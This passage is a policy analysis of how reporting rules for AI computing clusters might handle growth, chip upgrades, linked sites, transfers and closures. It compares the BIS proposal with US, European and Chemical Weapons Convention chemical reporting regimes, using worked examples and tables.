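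Capacity bands would require even less reporting. A rule could divide holders into those between 1 and 2 × 10²⁰ operations per second, those between 2 and 4 × 10²⁰, and so on, and require a report only when a holder enters a new band. Companies might prefer this because it doesn't reveal their exact capacity. But the example site would grow from 110,000 to 200,000 H100s without leaving its band, since its capacity would go from 1.1 to 1.98 × 10²⁰ at 16-bit precision, or from 2.2 to 3.96 × 10²⁰ at 8-bit precision. Narrower bands would require the site to report the expansion, but they would also reveal more about each company's capacity.

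Both the BIS proposal and the draft treaty require advance notice, the only trigger that lets officials act before the chips are running. Advance notice makes more work for the holder when plans change, because the holder must send a correction or the record will be wrong.

The table compares the options for a holder whose capacity grows 2.5 times a year.

| Trigger | Reports a year | Longest delay | Likely error |
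|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly dates, 15 days to file | 4 | 3.5 months | Understated by up to 1.3 times if growth is smooth |
| Each change, 14 days to file | A few to more than a thousand | 14 days | The latest addition is missing for up to 14 days |
| 25% step, 14 days to file | About 4 | 14 days after the step; no limit for smaller additions | Understated by up to 1.25 times, or more if a large addition is awaiting its report |
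| Bands that double, 14 days to file | 1 or 2 | 14 days after a new band; no limit within a band | Up to 2 times within a band |
| Quarterly notice of six months' plans | 4, plus corrections | None for additions in the plans | Overstated when construction is late |

For a rule with a few dozen filers or fewer, quarterly reports of current capacity and six months of plans seem the best basis. Their main weakness is large unplanned purchases, which a 14-day notice for any addition above 50,000 H100-equivalents would cover. New Carlisle would have triggered four such notices between June 2025 and October 2026, a small burden for a site that cost $39 billion.

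### New chips in old racks

A company can increase its capacity without having more chips. If it replaced 110,000 H100s with the same number of B300s, its capacity would rise to about 275,000 H100-equivalents, at Epoch AI's ratio of roughly 2.5 to one, while a report that gave only the number of chips would stay the same. Newer chips draw more power, so the company might not have enough electricity to replace them all, but replacing some can be enough to cross a reporting threshold. For example, a site with 80,000 H100s is below the BIS threshold at 16-bit precision. Replacing a fifth of them with B300s would give it about 104,000 H100-equivalents, which is above the threshold.

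Under the BIS proposal, that company would probably have to report because it was developing a cluster above 10²⁰. The answer is less clear for a cluster already above the threshold. Under the added-machines reading, the new chips might even count in full, without subtracting the old ones. Updates should list how many chips of each type were installed and how many were removed, so that officials can see the net change. Replacing a broken chip with an identical one changes only the serial numbers, which can wait for the next regular report.

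### A new link between two reported sites

Suppose a company has reported two separate clusters of 110,000 H100s each, then connects them with a link fast enough for them to count as one cluster of 220,000. Its total capacity is the same, so a trigger based on a percentage of that total would not be met. Yet the company may now be able to train a model across both sites that neither site could have trained alone in the same time.

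BIS might have counted laying the link as "developing" a cluster, but it didn't address links between existing clusters. The preamble's duty to report changes would apply only if the earlier answers had described the network, which isn't among the topics BIS requires. A rule could make a new link a reportable event and require the holder to name the sites on both ends. Officials would then mark the two existing entries as connected instead of adding a third for the same chips.

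The November 2026 export rule handles links between sites better. It requires a licence when a data centre provides more than 12 million units of Total Processing Performance (about 760 H100s) to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster explains that the threshold also applies across "linked data centers", which work as one by sharing resources, balancing workloads and replicating data. If two sites each supplied 500 H100s to such customers, neither would exceed the threshold alone, but linking them would apparently put the operator over it. The firm advises operators with several sites to check whether the sites count together and to consider keeping computing for these customers separate.

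### Transfers and changes of customer

When one American company sells a reportable cluster to another, the buyer now possesses it and has to notify BIS. The seller has no applicable activity, so under the rule text it can send its usual affirmation. BIS would then have the cluster on file under two owners until someone noticed. If the buyer were a foreign company outside the rule, BIS would have only the seller's old report, for a cluster the seller no longer owned. Asking the seller to name the buyer and the date of the sale would solve both problems.

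The 14-day notice of planned transfers in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty applies to moves within a country as well as abroad. For an international transfer, the treaty also requires the sending and receiving governments to agree with its technical body on the route, custody during the journey and receipt of the chips. This gives officials a record of the chips in transit, when they aren't part of any cluster.

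A cluster can also change customers while its chips and owner stay the same. The November 2026 rule covers some of these changes. If a data centre abroad starts providing more than the permitted amount of computing to customers based in the restricted countries, the Bureau of Industry and Security requires the owner, the operator or whoever else makes the transfer to get a licence. Data centres that were already serving such customers before the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027. A capacity report wouldn't show a change of customers unless it had to name the main ones.

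### Reductions and closures

Capacity can also fall and then recover between reports. Epoch AI puts Colossus 1, another SpaceXAI site, at 280,000 H100-equivalents in July 2025, 210,000 in September and 280,000 again in November. Its table doesn't give the reason. End-of-quarter reports would have shown 200,000 in June, 210,000 in September and 280,000 in December, which looks like steady growth. If the missing 70,000 had been running elsewhere, officials would have needed reports of both the removal and the return to find out.

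Under the rule text, a company doesn't have to report a reduction, because removing chips is not an applicable activity. A company that has reported 200,000 H100s could close its site and sell them in four lots of 50,000 to companies that own no others. Each lot is just below 10²⁰ operations per second, even on 8-bit numbers, so none of the buyers would have to report a cluster. The seller would affirm for seven quarters that it had no applicable activities, and then stop. All 200,000 chips could still be running, and BIS would have no record of where they had gone. To prevent this, a rule could require a final report with the closing date and the recipients of the chips.

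## How United States chemical rules compare

American companies have reported hazardous chemicals to public authorities since 1987, so drafters of chemical rules have long experience deciding what to add together, when a company must file and what happens when its stocks grow. The Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act gives emergency services an inventory of local chemicals. The Risk Management Program makes companies with large quantities of certain substances plan for accidents. The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), which lapsed in 2023, were meant to find chemicals that terrorists might steal or release. The three programs use different thresholds and count quantities differently.

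### Thresholds under the right-to-know act

Congress passed the right-to-know act in 1986, two years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The act's reporting rules are in Parts 355 and 370 of title 40 of the Code of Federal Regulations.

Part 355 covers emergency planning for a list of extremely hazardous substances. Each has a threshold planning quantity, which for sulfuric acid is 1,000 pounds (454 kg). Under *Who Must Comply*, in the government's online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), a facility must join local emergency planning once it holds the threshold quantity of any listed substance. State officials can also designate a facility that holds less, after public notice and a chance to comment.

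The yearly inventory in Part 370 has lower thresholds for some of the same substances. According to eCFR's *Hazardous Chemical Reporting*, a facility must report an extremely hazardous substance at 500 pounds or its planning quantity, whichever is lower. The threshold for most other hazardous chemicals is 10,000 pounds. There is no complete list of these, but a chemical generally counts if workplace-safety rules require a safety data sheet, a standard document that describes its dangers.

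EPA adopted the 10,000-pound and 500-pound thresholds for only the first two years of reporting and planned to replace them with zero. They are still in force for routine reports, but the threshold is zero when officials request information. If the fire department asks for inventory details about a smaller quantity, the facility has 30 days to provide them. A compute rule could also set a high threshold for routine reports and let officials question anyone below it. BIS did something similar in January 2024, when it chose who would receive its survey.

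The act exempts chemicals in household use, and those in research laboratories and hospitals under the direct supervision of a qualified person. BIS made no comparable exception for university clusters.

### Adding up a facility's chemicals

A company adds up all the sulfuric acid at its facility, whether it is in one tank or many batteries. For a mixture, it multiplies the weight by the concentration, so 150 pounds of a liquid that is 20% acid contains 30 pounds of acid. It can ignore an extremely hazardous substance (EHS) that makes up 1% or less of a mixture. EPA says in *Must a facility aggregate EHSs from different mixtures?* that the company must add up the amounts in all its mixtures even if each mixture weighs less than 10,000 pounds.

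A company can report either the acid in its batteries or the whole mixture, so two facilities with identical batteries could list different main quantities. But a company that reports the mixture must also give the amount of each extremely hazardous substance in it. BIS could have treated numerical precision the same way, by letting companies choose a format if they named it and also gave a figure in a standard format.

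A facility includes the buildings and equipment on a single site, or on "contiguous or adjacent sites", that the same person owns or operates. Companies under common control count as the same person. If a company owned two warehouses on neighbouring plots, each with 400 pounds of acid, it would have to report 800 pounds. If the warehouses were on opposite sides of a city, neither would reach the 500-pound threshold and the company could leave the acid out of its inventory.

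S. 4727, the Senate bill on AI data centres, describes location in nearly the same words as the right-to-know act, but it does not require common control and it adds "otherwise connected sites". The act's definition is easier to apply to a business park with several unrelated tenants, because each company counts only what it owns or operates.

### Deadlines and the yearly inventory

A facility must notify the state emergency response commission and the local emergency planning committee within 60 days of becoming subject to the planning rules, according to eCFR's *How to Comply*. It must also name an emergency coordinator by then. Under Indiana's guidance, *EPCRA Section 302*, the 60 days start with the first shipment or production of the substance on site. That is a much clearer starting point than "developing" a cluster.

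After that, the facility has 30 days to tell the local committee about any change that "may be relevant to emergency planning". The rule gives no percentage or minimum quantity, so the company has to judge. A new tank of toxic gas beside a school is clearly relevant, but a few more batteries in an existing room may not be. This is less demanding than BIS's preamble, in which the agency asked companies to report any addition, update or change.

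When a hazardous chemical first reaches its inventory threshold, the facility has three months to submit a safety data sheet or add the chemical to a list. It must update the sheet or list within three months of discovering significant new information about the hazard. Buying more of the same chemical normally doesn't require another data sheet.

By 1 March each year, the facility also files an inventory for the previous calendar year. The federal regulations allow a general form, called Tier I, or a detailed one, called Tier II. As EPA noted in *Technical Amendments to the EPCRA Hazardous Chemical Inventory Reporting Requirements* (2025), every state now requires Tier II. For each chemical, the form asks for:

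- the largest amount present on any day and the daily average
- the number of days it was on site
- the type and conditions of storage
- its precise location

The filer reports amounts as range codes, though a state may ask for exact figures, and certifies under penalty of law that the report is accurate. The inventory, the data sheets and the planning notice all describe chemicals that have already arrived. The federal rules do not require a forecast, whereas BIS wanted six months of plans.

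The 2025 proposal would change how companies classify hazards, but not the thresholds or deadlines. According to Trinity Consultants' *Updates to Tier II Reporting* (2026), it would raise the number of hazard categories to 114. EPA had tried to adopt the same changes directly, but withdrew that version in January 2026 after objections. In August the online Code showed amendments to Part 370 as pending.

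### A data centre that adds a battery hall

Data centres have large batteries that keep the servers running during a power cut until diesel generators start. Suppose a small data centre opens with 100 lead-acid batteries, each containing 20 pounds of liquid that is 35% sulfuric acid by weight:

100 × 20 × 0.35 = 700 pounds of acid

That is above the inventory threshold of 500 pounds but below the planning quantity of 1,000 pounds. The site also has 20,000 gallons of diesel, which weighs 142,000 pounds at about 7.1 pounds a gallon. This is far above the general threshold of 10,000 pounds, which about 1,400 gallons would reach. The higher diesel threshold of 100,000 gallons applies only to underground tanks at retail filling stations.

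The household-product exemption probably doesn't cover large industrial batteries, because it depends on similar packaging as well as the same concentration. The company might still claim it, since car batteries also contain acid.

In September the company adds a hall with 400 more batteries and another 20,000 gallons of diesel. The site now has 3,500 pounds of acid and 284,000 pounds of diesel. The following February it adds another 200 batteries.

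| Date | Acid on site | What the company must file |
|---|---|---|
| 10 May 2027, site opens | 700 pounds | Data sheets or a list for acid and diesel, by 10 August 2027 |
| 15 September 2027, battery hall opens | 3,500 pounds | Planning notice and name of coordinator, by 14 November 2027 |
| 1 February 2028, more batteries arrive | 4,900 pounds | Change notice if relevant to emergency planning, by 2 March 2028 |
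| 1 March 2028 | 4,900 pounds | Tier II inventory for 2027, with a maximum of 3,500 pounds of acid |

In September, the company sends a planning notice for the acid because the hall takes the total above 1,000 pounds. It doesn't send another data sheet for the acid. Diesel has no planning quantity, but once the acid has brought the site into emergency planning, a later change in the diesel supply could require a notice too.

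Much of the growth does not show in the range codes. The code for acid covers 1,000 to 4,999 pounds, so it would be the same for 3,500 pounds in 2027 and 4,900 pounds in 2028. The diesel code covers 100,000 to 499,999 pounds and would have been the same without the second delivery. A fire crew would prepare for the smaller or larger amount in much the same way, but a code that covers a fivefold range would be a poor record of computing capacity.

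| | Right-to-know act | BIS proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | Proposed, never final |
| What the holder adds up | Pounds of each chemical | Operations per second of all chips in a cluster |
| Boundary | One site or adjacent sites under common control | Machines connected at over 300 Gbit/s |
| First filing | Up to 60 days or three months after the threshold, depending on the filing | Quarterly notice covering six months of plans |
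| Growth | Relevant changes within 30 days, plus the yearly inventory | Unclear in the rule text |
| No growth | Inventory every year | Filing can end after seven affirmations |
| Who sees the report | State and local officials, fire department, public on request | BIS, in confidence |

The row on holdings that don't grow shows a difference between the rules. A data centre that keeps its diesel for twenty years files an inventory every year, because having the diesel creates the duty to file. By contrast, the owner of an unchanged cluster could have dropped out of BIS's records.

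### Connected tanks and the Risk Management Program

EPA's Risk Management Program, in Part 68 of the same title, applies to listed toxic and flammable substances. A company with more than the threshold quantity in one "process" must file a plan covering its accident history, its prevention measures and what could happen in a serious release. Neither ordinary battery acid nor diesel is on the list, so the example data centre wouldn't need a plan for either.

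In its answer to *What is the definition of "process"?*, EPA treats vessels as one process if they are connected or if the same release could involve them. Suppose a plant has two tanks that each hold 6,000 pounds of butane, and the threshold for butane is 10,000 pounds. If a pipe connects the tanks, the plant has one process with 12,000 pounds and must file. If the tanks are unconnected and too far apart for one release to involve both, it has two processes below the threshold. EPA confirms in *Aggregating a substance located in multiple processes* that the company doesn't add the two amounts together in that case.

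This is very similar to the case of the two towns with 60,000 H100s each, which might or might not count as one cluster under the BIS proposal. The network link corresponds to the pipe, but the BIS proposal set a minimum network speed, while EPA's definition has no minimum pipe size. The proposal also had no equivalent of EPA's second test, which can group tanks that no pipe connects.

EPA sets no fixed distance for that second test. Its archived guidance, *Process identification and distance between vessels*, gives the example of two vessels at opposite ends of a large warehouse. They might count as one process if a fire could engulf the whole room. The owner has to make a reasonable determination and should record the reasons.

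For clusters, an equivalent test would count machines together if they could work on the same training run, whatever the speed of the link. This would be hard to apply, because almost any two sites with an internet connection could train something together given enough time. A drafter would have to specify how large a run and how much delay to assume. The written record would be much easier to copy. A company that decided its fibre link between two towns didn't count could keep its reasons on file for an inspector to request later.

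EPA's rules also don't add different substances together, whereas the BIS proposal counted all types of chip towards one total. In *Determining thresholds for different chemicals in interconnected vessels*, EPA considered a plant with 6,000 pounds of butane in one vessel and 6,000 pounds of propane in a connected one. The vessels form one process, but that process isn't covered because the company compares each substance with its own threshold.

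### When a risk management plan needs updating

The first plan is due by the day the substance exceeds the threshold in a process. EPA explains in *When must RMPs be submitted, updated, and corrected?* that a company may pass the threshold by bringing in a new substance or increasing the amount of one it already has. The table gives the later deadlines from eCFR's *Risk Management Plan*.

| Event | Deadline |
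|---|---|
| Another regulated substance exceeds its threshold, or a new process does | Updated plan by that day |
| A change requires a new hazard review | Six months |
| A change requires a new analysis of effects outside the site | Six months |
| A change alters the program level, which sets how strict the prevention duties are | Six months |
| EPA adds a substance to the list | Three years |
| A reportable accident occurs | Correction within six months, or with the next update if sooner |
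| Emergency contact details change | Correction within one month |
| The site is no longer covered | De-registration within six months |
| None of these changes occurs | Full update after five years |

A full update restarts the five-year period, while a new telephone number needs only a correction. De-registration explicitly notifies EPA that a site is no longer covered, whereas BIS's quarterly affirmations would not have made clear that a cluster was no longer covered.

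Once a substance is above the threshold, buying more of it doesn't automatically require an update. One test is how far the harmful effects of a release would reach. The regulation reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Review and update* requires a new analysis if a change could reasonably be expected to double or halve that distance. In EPA's standard calculation for an exploding cloud of flammable vapour, distance grows with the cube root of the quantity:

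2³ = 8

The quantity would therefore have to grow eightfold before the distance doubled. In practice, the growth would probably require a new hazard review long before that point. Still, the calculation shows why a compute rule can't simply copy the factor of two, which in a chemical plan applies to how far the danger extends. Doubling computing capacity halves the time a given training run takes.

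EPA's *Common Sense Approach to Chemical Accident Prevention Proposed Rule* (2026) would relax program requirements that the agency strengthened in 2024. The law firm Spencer Fane still described it as a proposal in August 2026, in *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026). EPA last amended the section on updates in 2019, so the deadlines in the table predate the 2024 changes.

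### The lapsed anti-terrorism standards

The Department of Homeland Security ran the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) from 2007. The department listed more than 300 "chemicals of interest" and set at least one screening threshold for each, depending on whether the concern was theft, sabotage or a release. A facility that reached a threshold had 60 days to complete an online questionnaire called a Top-Screen.

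DHS used the answers to decide which facilities were high-risk. Those facilities then had to assess their weaknesses and adopt a security plan, while the others had little more to do. After a material change to its operations or site, a high-risk facility had 60 days to submit a revised Top-Screen.

This sequence resembles BIS's plan to follow a short notice with detailed questions. But DHS used the first filing to sort facilities by risk, which let many of them file once and avoid the full programme. Sorting reports this way would be useful under a low compute threshold, because officials might receive thousands of reports and have time to examine only a few.

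Congress let the program's authority expire on 28 July 2023. The agency running it could no longer require Top-Screens, inspect sites or enforce security plans, which released about 3,200 high-risk facilities from these duties. The regulations remained in the Code of Federal Regulations, but a company that acquired a dangerous chemical on 29 July didn't have to tell DHS. A compute rule based on the Defense Production Act could lapse in the same way, since Congress renews most of that act for limited periods.

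### The explosion in West, Texas

On 17 April 2013, a fire at the West Fertilizer Company in West, Texas, caused about 30 tons of ammonium nitrate to explode. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial chemical accidents, counted 15 deaths, including 12 emergency responders, and more than 260 injuries.

The company had reported up to 270 tons of ammonium nitrate to the Texas Department of State Health Services in its Tier II inventory for 2012. DHS had received no Top-Screen from the company, although its threshold for this kind of fertiliser was one ton (2,000 pounds). The company had also filed a risk management plan with EPA for its ammonia, but ammonium nitrate wasn't on EPA's list.

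DHS could have found the company by comparing its own records with the Texas inventory. Finding it might not have prevented the disaster, because DHS listed this fertiliser mainly as something terrorists could steal to make bombs, and a security plan might have done nothing about the fire. The Texas inventory didn't prevent the disaster either, since someone still had to turn it into a plan that the firefighters knew. The Chemical Safety Board found that they had too little training and information about the risk that the fertiliser would explode.

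The same gap could easily appear with computing capacity. A state energy office might know that a building draws 100 megawatts while BIS has no report of a cluster there. Neither office would notice the mismatch unless someone was allowed and assigned to compare their records.

West also shows that a yearly maximum can differ from the amount on site on a given day. Federal investigators estimated that the plant had 40 to 60 tons when the fire began, far less than the 270 tons it reported in its inventory for 2012. Fertiliser stocks rise and fall with deliveries and the farming season, so the difference alone doesn't show that the inventory was wrong.

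### Where chemicals and chips differ

Chemical reports are mainly for people near the site. A fire crew needs to know which room contains the acid, and residents may want to know what is stored beside their homes. Anyone can ask the state or local authorities in writing for a facility's Tier II information, and the authorities have 45 days to respond. The company can ask the authorities to keep a chemical's exact location from the public, but it can't withhold the location from the fire department, which may also inspect the site.

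The case for making chemical inventories public doesn't apply to computing capacity. A cluster's operations per second are of almost no use to a firefighter. The batteries, diesel and cooling equipment matter much more in a fire, and the right-to-know act already covers many of the chemicals involved. Information about who could train a large model is mainly useful to national officials, and publishing it could reveal a company's plans to competitors or help someone choose a target for sabotage. There may be other reasons to publish national totals.

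Chemical and computing hazards also differ. A tank of toxic gas can leak while nobody is using it, and a larger tank can usually do more harm. Nobody can misuse a model on a cluster while it sits idle, and the cluster's later use depends on the software and the customer. A dangerous model can also be copied to machines elsewhere after training.

Distance also matters less for chips. Butane tanks in two distant towns can't feed the same fire, so a rule for accidents can safely treat them separately, but chips in those towns may be able to train the same model if the link between them is fast enough. A chemical threshold can also keep its meaning for decades, because five hundred pounds of acid will be as corrosive in ten years as it is now, whereas better algorithms could make the same computing capacity far more useful within a year or two.

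Chemical stocks also usually grow more slowly, because a company needs somewhere to store them and normally buys what its business will use, so the annual inventory works reasonably well. If a company's stock grows by 5% a year, it will be only about 6% above the last year-end figure when the next inventory is due, whereas computing capacity could be nearly three times the figure on file.

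## How European and international chemical rules compare

European law on chemical accidents combines different substances into one total and requires companies to announce growth in advance. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, governments declare what their chemical plants did last year and are expected to do next year. BIS left gaps on most of these points. The MIRI agreement takes some of its ideas from the Convention, but not the system of yearly declarations.

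### Seveso III and its two tiers

In 1976 a chemical plant near Seveso, in northern Italy, released a cloud of toxic dioxin over the surrounding towns. The European Union's law on chemical accidents is named after the town. The current version, Seveso III (*Directive 2012/18/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2012), applies to an "establishment", meaning the whole location under an operator's control where dangerous substances are present.

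The Directive sets two thresholds for most substances. An operator that reaches the lower one has to notify the authorities and write a policy for preventing major accidents. At the upper one, the operator also needs a safety report and an emergency plan.

| Substance | Lower tier, tonnes | Upper tier, tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen | 5 | 50 |
| Chlorine | 10 | 25 |
| Liquefied flammable gas, such as propane | 50 | 200 |
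| Ammonium nitrate, fertiliser grade | 1,250 | 5,000 |
| Diesel and other petroleum products | 2,500 | 25,000 |

These quantities are far above the American ones. A company in the United States reports diesel at 10,000 pounds, or 4.5 tonnes, about 1/550 of the European lower tier. The small data centre with the new battery hall would hold 129 tonnes of diesel and would have no duties under Seveso III. A large AI site could still reach the lower tier. Diesel generators burn roughly 0.23 tonnes per megawatt-hour, so a site that draws 230 megawatts and stores two days of fuel needs about 2,540 tonnes.

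One chemical can have several thresholds. The West Fertilizer Company reported 270 tons (245 tonnes) of ammonium nitrate, well below the lower-tier threshold for fertiliser grade. But if the fertiliser failed a standard detonation test, the upper-tier threshold would be 50 tonnes.

Operators count the largest quantity that is present "or likely to be present" at any one time. A compute rule with the same wording would probably include chips on order, so a company with 60,000 H100s installed and another 60,000 due at the same site would already count 120,000. The BIS text instead describes a cluster "having" its capacity.

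### Adding different substances together

A site can be dangerous even if no single substance reaches its threshold. The Directive therefore has a summation rule, which divides the quantity of each substance by that substance's threshold and adds the results:

q₁/Q₁ + q₂/Q₂ + q₃/Q₃ + … ≥ 1

Here q is the quantity on site and Q is the threshold. If the total reaches 1, the site has to comply. Suppose a factory stores three flammable gases:

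| Gas | On site, tonnes | Share of lower threshold | Share of upper threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen | 2 | 2/5 = 0.40 | 2/50 = 0.04 |
| Acetylene | 1 | 1/5 = 0.20 | 1/50 = 0.02 |
| Propane | 25 | 25/50 = 0.50 | 25/200 = 0.125 |
| Total | 28 | 1.10 | 0.185 |

The factory is a lower-tier site, although it has at most half the threshold quantity of any one gas. EPA's Risk Management Program compares each substance with its own threshold, so it would not have added the gases together.

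Operators do the sum three times, once each for health, physical and environmental hazards. If the factory also had 0.18 tonnes of phosgene, a toxic gas whose lower threshold is 0.3 tonnes, it would add 0.6 to the health sum, and the physical sum would stay at 1.10. The law would not cover a site with 0.6 in each of two sums, because a poisoning risk and a fire risk don't add up to one larger risk of either kind.

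Chips of different types can go through the same calculation. About 101,000 H100s or 40,000 B300s reach the BIS threshold on 16-bit numbers, so a cluster with 60,000 H100s and 20,000 B300s gives:

60,000/101,000 + 20,000/40,000 ≈ 0.59 + 0.50 = 1.09

Converting the B300s to H100-equivalents first gives about 110,000, which is also 1.09 times the threshold. The two methods always give the same ratio, apart from rounding, because the number of chips needed to reach a threshold is the threshold divided by the speed of one chip.

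The weights for chemicals are less objective than those for computing. Engineers can measure how much faster a B300 is than an H100, but lawmakers had to judge how many tonnes of propane are as dangerous as one tonne of hydrogen. They chose ten for the lower tier and four for the upper, so a chemical site has to calculate a separate total for each tier, whereas a computing site would need only one total for any number of tiers.

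The three hazard groups are a better comparison for how Scher and colleagues treat memory, which their draft limits separately from computing capacity. NVIDIA's H200 is about as fast as the H100 but has 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80. Ten H200s have 63% of the permitted capacity but 110% of the permitted memory. They exceed the limit because, as in the Directive, the percentages are counted separately and one above 100% is enough.

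### One substance under different conditions

The numerical precision of a chip also has a rough chemical equivalent in the conditions under which a substance is kept or used. *Directive 2012/18/EU (Seveso-III-Directive) Questions & Answers* (2018) records non-binding conclusions that the Seveso Expert Group reached with European Commission staff. One question concerned a site with 5,000 tonnes of the flammable solvent o-xylene at ordinary temperature, 10 tonnes under heat and pressure, and 5 tonnes in use above its boiling point. Hot or pressurised solvent is more dangerous, so its thresholds are lower.

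The group's answer was to treat the three quantities as if they were different substances. For the upper tier, the sum is:

5,000/50,000 + 10/200 + 5/50 = 0.25

If the operator had to compare all 5,015 tonnes with the strictest threshold of 50 tonnes, the site would exceed it by a factor of about 100. But the group added that it would be prudent to assume the worst where conditions fluctuate.

The advice on fluctuating conditions seems more relevant for chips, because an owner can switch a chip between 16-bit and 8-bit work without changing the hardware. That advice supports rating each chip at the fastest format it can use for training.

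### Notice before an increase

The European Union requires the operator of a new site to notify the authorities a reasonable period before construction or operation starts. The operator must also give advance notice of any significant increase or decrease in the quantity of a dangerous substance, and of the site's permanent closure. This is more demanding than the American right-to-know act, which gives a company 30 days after a relevant change to report it. The European rule also covers reductions and closures, which a company could have left out under the BIS rule text.

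The Directive doesn't say what makes an increase significant. According to the Seveso Expert Group, 10% may well be reasonable in many cases but too lenient for very large stocks. The group pointed to the figure the Directive uses for reporting accidents, which is 5% of the upper-tier threshold. For chlorine that is 1.25 tonnes, whereas a site with 100 tonnes could add eight times as much, or 10 tonnes, before it reached 10%.

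The group's reasoning supports pairing a percentage with a fixed limit, which would also suit very large clusters such as Abilene.

Before making a change that could turn a lower-tier site into an upper-tier one, the operator must review its safety documents, update them where necessary and tell the authorities (European Union, Article 11). A compute rule with two tiers could likewise require operators to answer detailed security questions before a cluster passes the upper threshold.

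The Seveso Directive has no exemption for short periods, and the Seveso Expert Group concluded that it can apply to sites that exceed a threshold for less than six months. The group also suggested that operators who briefly fall below a threshold might keep complying, to avoid submitting everything again. Short periods matter at least as much for computing, since a large cluster can finish a reportable training run within a month. If short periods were exempt, two companies that linked their sites for a month could argue that the arrangement was too brief to count.

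### Domino effects and linked data centres

A fire at one chemical site can set off an explosion at the site next door. Article 9 of the Directive deals with these "domino effects". The authorities must identify establishments whose position, proximity and stocks could make a major accident more likely or more serious. The operators must then exchange suitable information, account for the combined danger in their safety plans, and cooperate in informing the public.

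A domino rule looks promising for data centres that work together but have separate owners, as would happen if two companies each held one of the linked sites with 60,000 H100s. It would let an official treat the two sites as a group without pretending that they had one owner.

However, Article 9 applies only to sites that already meet a threshold by themselves, and it doesn't add neighbours' stocks together. If two adjacent factories each had a total of 0.8 under the summation rule, neither would become a Seveso site because of the other. A compute rule copied directly from Article 9 would therefore miss the two companies at 16-bit precision. It would help only at 8-bit precision, when each site exceeds the BIS threshold but officials may not realise that the sites are connected.

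Officials also use maps and inventories to identify domino groups, which are neighbouring chemical sites where a fire at one could spread to the others. Linked data centres, however, may be hundreds of kilometres apart. Their owners have to arrange the connection, so they know about it before any official does. Self-reporting therefore suits linked data centres better than it suits domino groups.

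The exchange of information would also need to change. A factory manager has a safety reason to know what is in the tanks next door, but two AI companies that share one project may compete on everything else. Each company could instead report its share of the computing capacity to the government, which would apply the threshold to the total.

### Chemical weapons thresholds

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, bans chemical weapons and sets up inspections by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Many ordinary products share ingredients with weapons, so the treaty also covers civilian industry. It sorts chemicals into three schedules.

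Schedule 1 contains weapons such as sarin and a few of their immediate precursors. A country may have no more than one tonne of these chemicals in total, for purposes such as research and protection. Schedule 2 contains chemicals that pose a significant risk but have some commercial uses. Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry makes in large quantities, including phosgene.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* sets one threshold for declaring a Schedule 2 plant site and another, ten times higher, for routine inspections. It sets a similar pair of thresholds for Schedule 3.

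| Chemicals | Declaration above | Routine inspection above |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2A, marked with an asterisk | 1 kilogram | 10 kilograms |
| Other Schedule 2A | 100 kilograms | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2B | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

For Schedule 2 chemicals, the amount is what a plant produced, processed or consumed in any of the previous three calendar years, or expects to in the next one, so a plant that stops work stays in the declarations for three more years. BIS proposed seven quarterly affirmations for a similar purpose, though they would have contained much less information about the site.

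The Chemical Weapons Convention's thresholds measure activity, so a warehouse that only stores a Schedule 2 chemical doesn't reach them, however much it holds. The closest equivalent in computing is a threshold on training compute, while a threshold on computing capacity is closer to Seveso III, which counts chemicals in storage.

The gap between the declaration and inspection thresholds could be useful for a rule like the BIS proposal. Companies could send a short notice at 10¹⁹ operations per second, or about 10,100 H100s at 16-bit precision, and answer detailed questions only at 10²⁰. Officials would then know about most large clusters before they became very large. Such a gap would suit the MIRI draft less well, because if routine inspections started at ten times the draft's limit, a hidden project with 160 H100s could reach the prohibited 10²⁴ operations in about 73 days.

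### Plants and plant sites

The Chemical Weapons Convention defines a "plant site", such as a whole chemical works, as one or more plants in the same locality under one operational control. A "plant" is a relatively self-contained area, structure or building within the site. Each plant contains one or more "units", the sets of equipment that make or use a chemical.

A government declares the site's name, operator and address. For each relevant plant, it gives the building, the main activities and the production capacity for each declared chemical. It also reports how much of each chemical the site produced, processed, consumed, imported and exported, and why.

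A cluster report could use the same structure, with a campus as the site and each data hall as a plant. It could give both the capacity of each hall and the number of operations the cluster performed in training. Officials would then have two figures that most proposals collect from different companies or don't collect together at all.

The distinction also leaves unclear whether output from several plants at one site should be added together. Suppose two plants at a site each make 600 kilograms of a Schedule 2B chemical. Neither exceeds the one-tonne threshold, but the site makes 1.2 tonnes. The annex refers to sites with "one or more" plants that exceed the threshold, which could mean that a single plant must exceed it or that the plants' combined output can. The British government's guidance on the form for planned activities, *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025), requires a record for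 each plant unless the site's total is below the threshold, which suggests that Britain adds the plants' output together.

The Convention doesn't combine sites in different towns, even if the same company owns them and one supplies the other. Drafters who want to count pooled capacity would need an extra rule for connections between sites.

### Past activities, plans and additions

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, governments file two declarations a year for Schedule 2 sites. The declaration of past activities is due within 90 days after the calendar year ends, by 31 March (30 March in a leap year). The declaration of planned activities is due at least 60 days before the next year begins, so the one for 2028 is due by 2 November 2027. This second declaration must include the expected periods of production, processing or consumption.

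If a site plans additional activity after the forecast, the government must declare it at least five days before it begins. The annex doesn't specify how much extra production of an already declared chemical counts as additional, so the rule is clearer for a new activity than for a small increase.

Companies have to report before these dates because their information goes through a national authority. According to NACWC's *Guidelines for filling-up declaration forms*, India's authority must send the plant sites' declarations to the OPCW by the March deadline. In the United States, BIS collects companies' declarations, so when it drafted its computing rule it already ran a reporting system with separate declarations for past activity, future activity and late changes.

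The table applies this calendar to the example site that grows from 80,000 to 110,000 H100s in November 2027 and to 200,000 in March 2028. The BIS dates are based on computing capacity at 16-bit precision. The last column assumes that computing capacity replaces chemical production as the trigger.

| Event | BIS proposal | Calendar modelled on the Convention |
|---|---|---|
| 110,000 H100s in November 2027 | 15 July 2027 | 2 November 2026 |
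| 200,000 H100s in March 2028 | 15 October 2027, if the expansion counts | 2 November 2027 |
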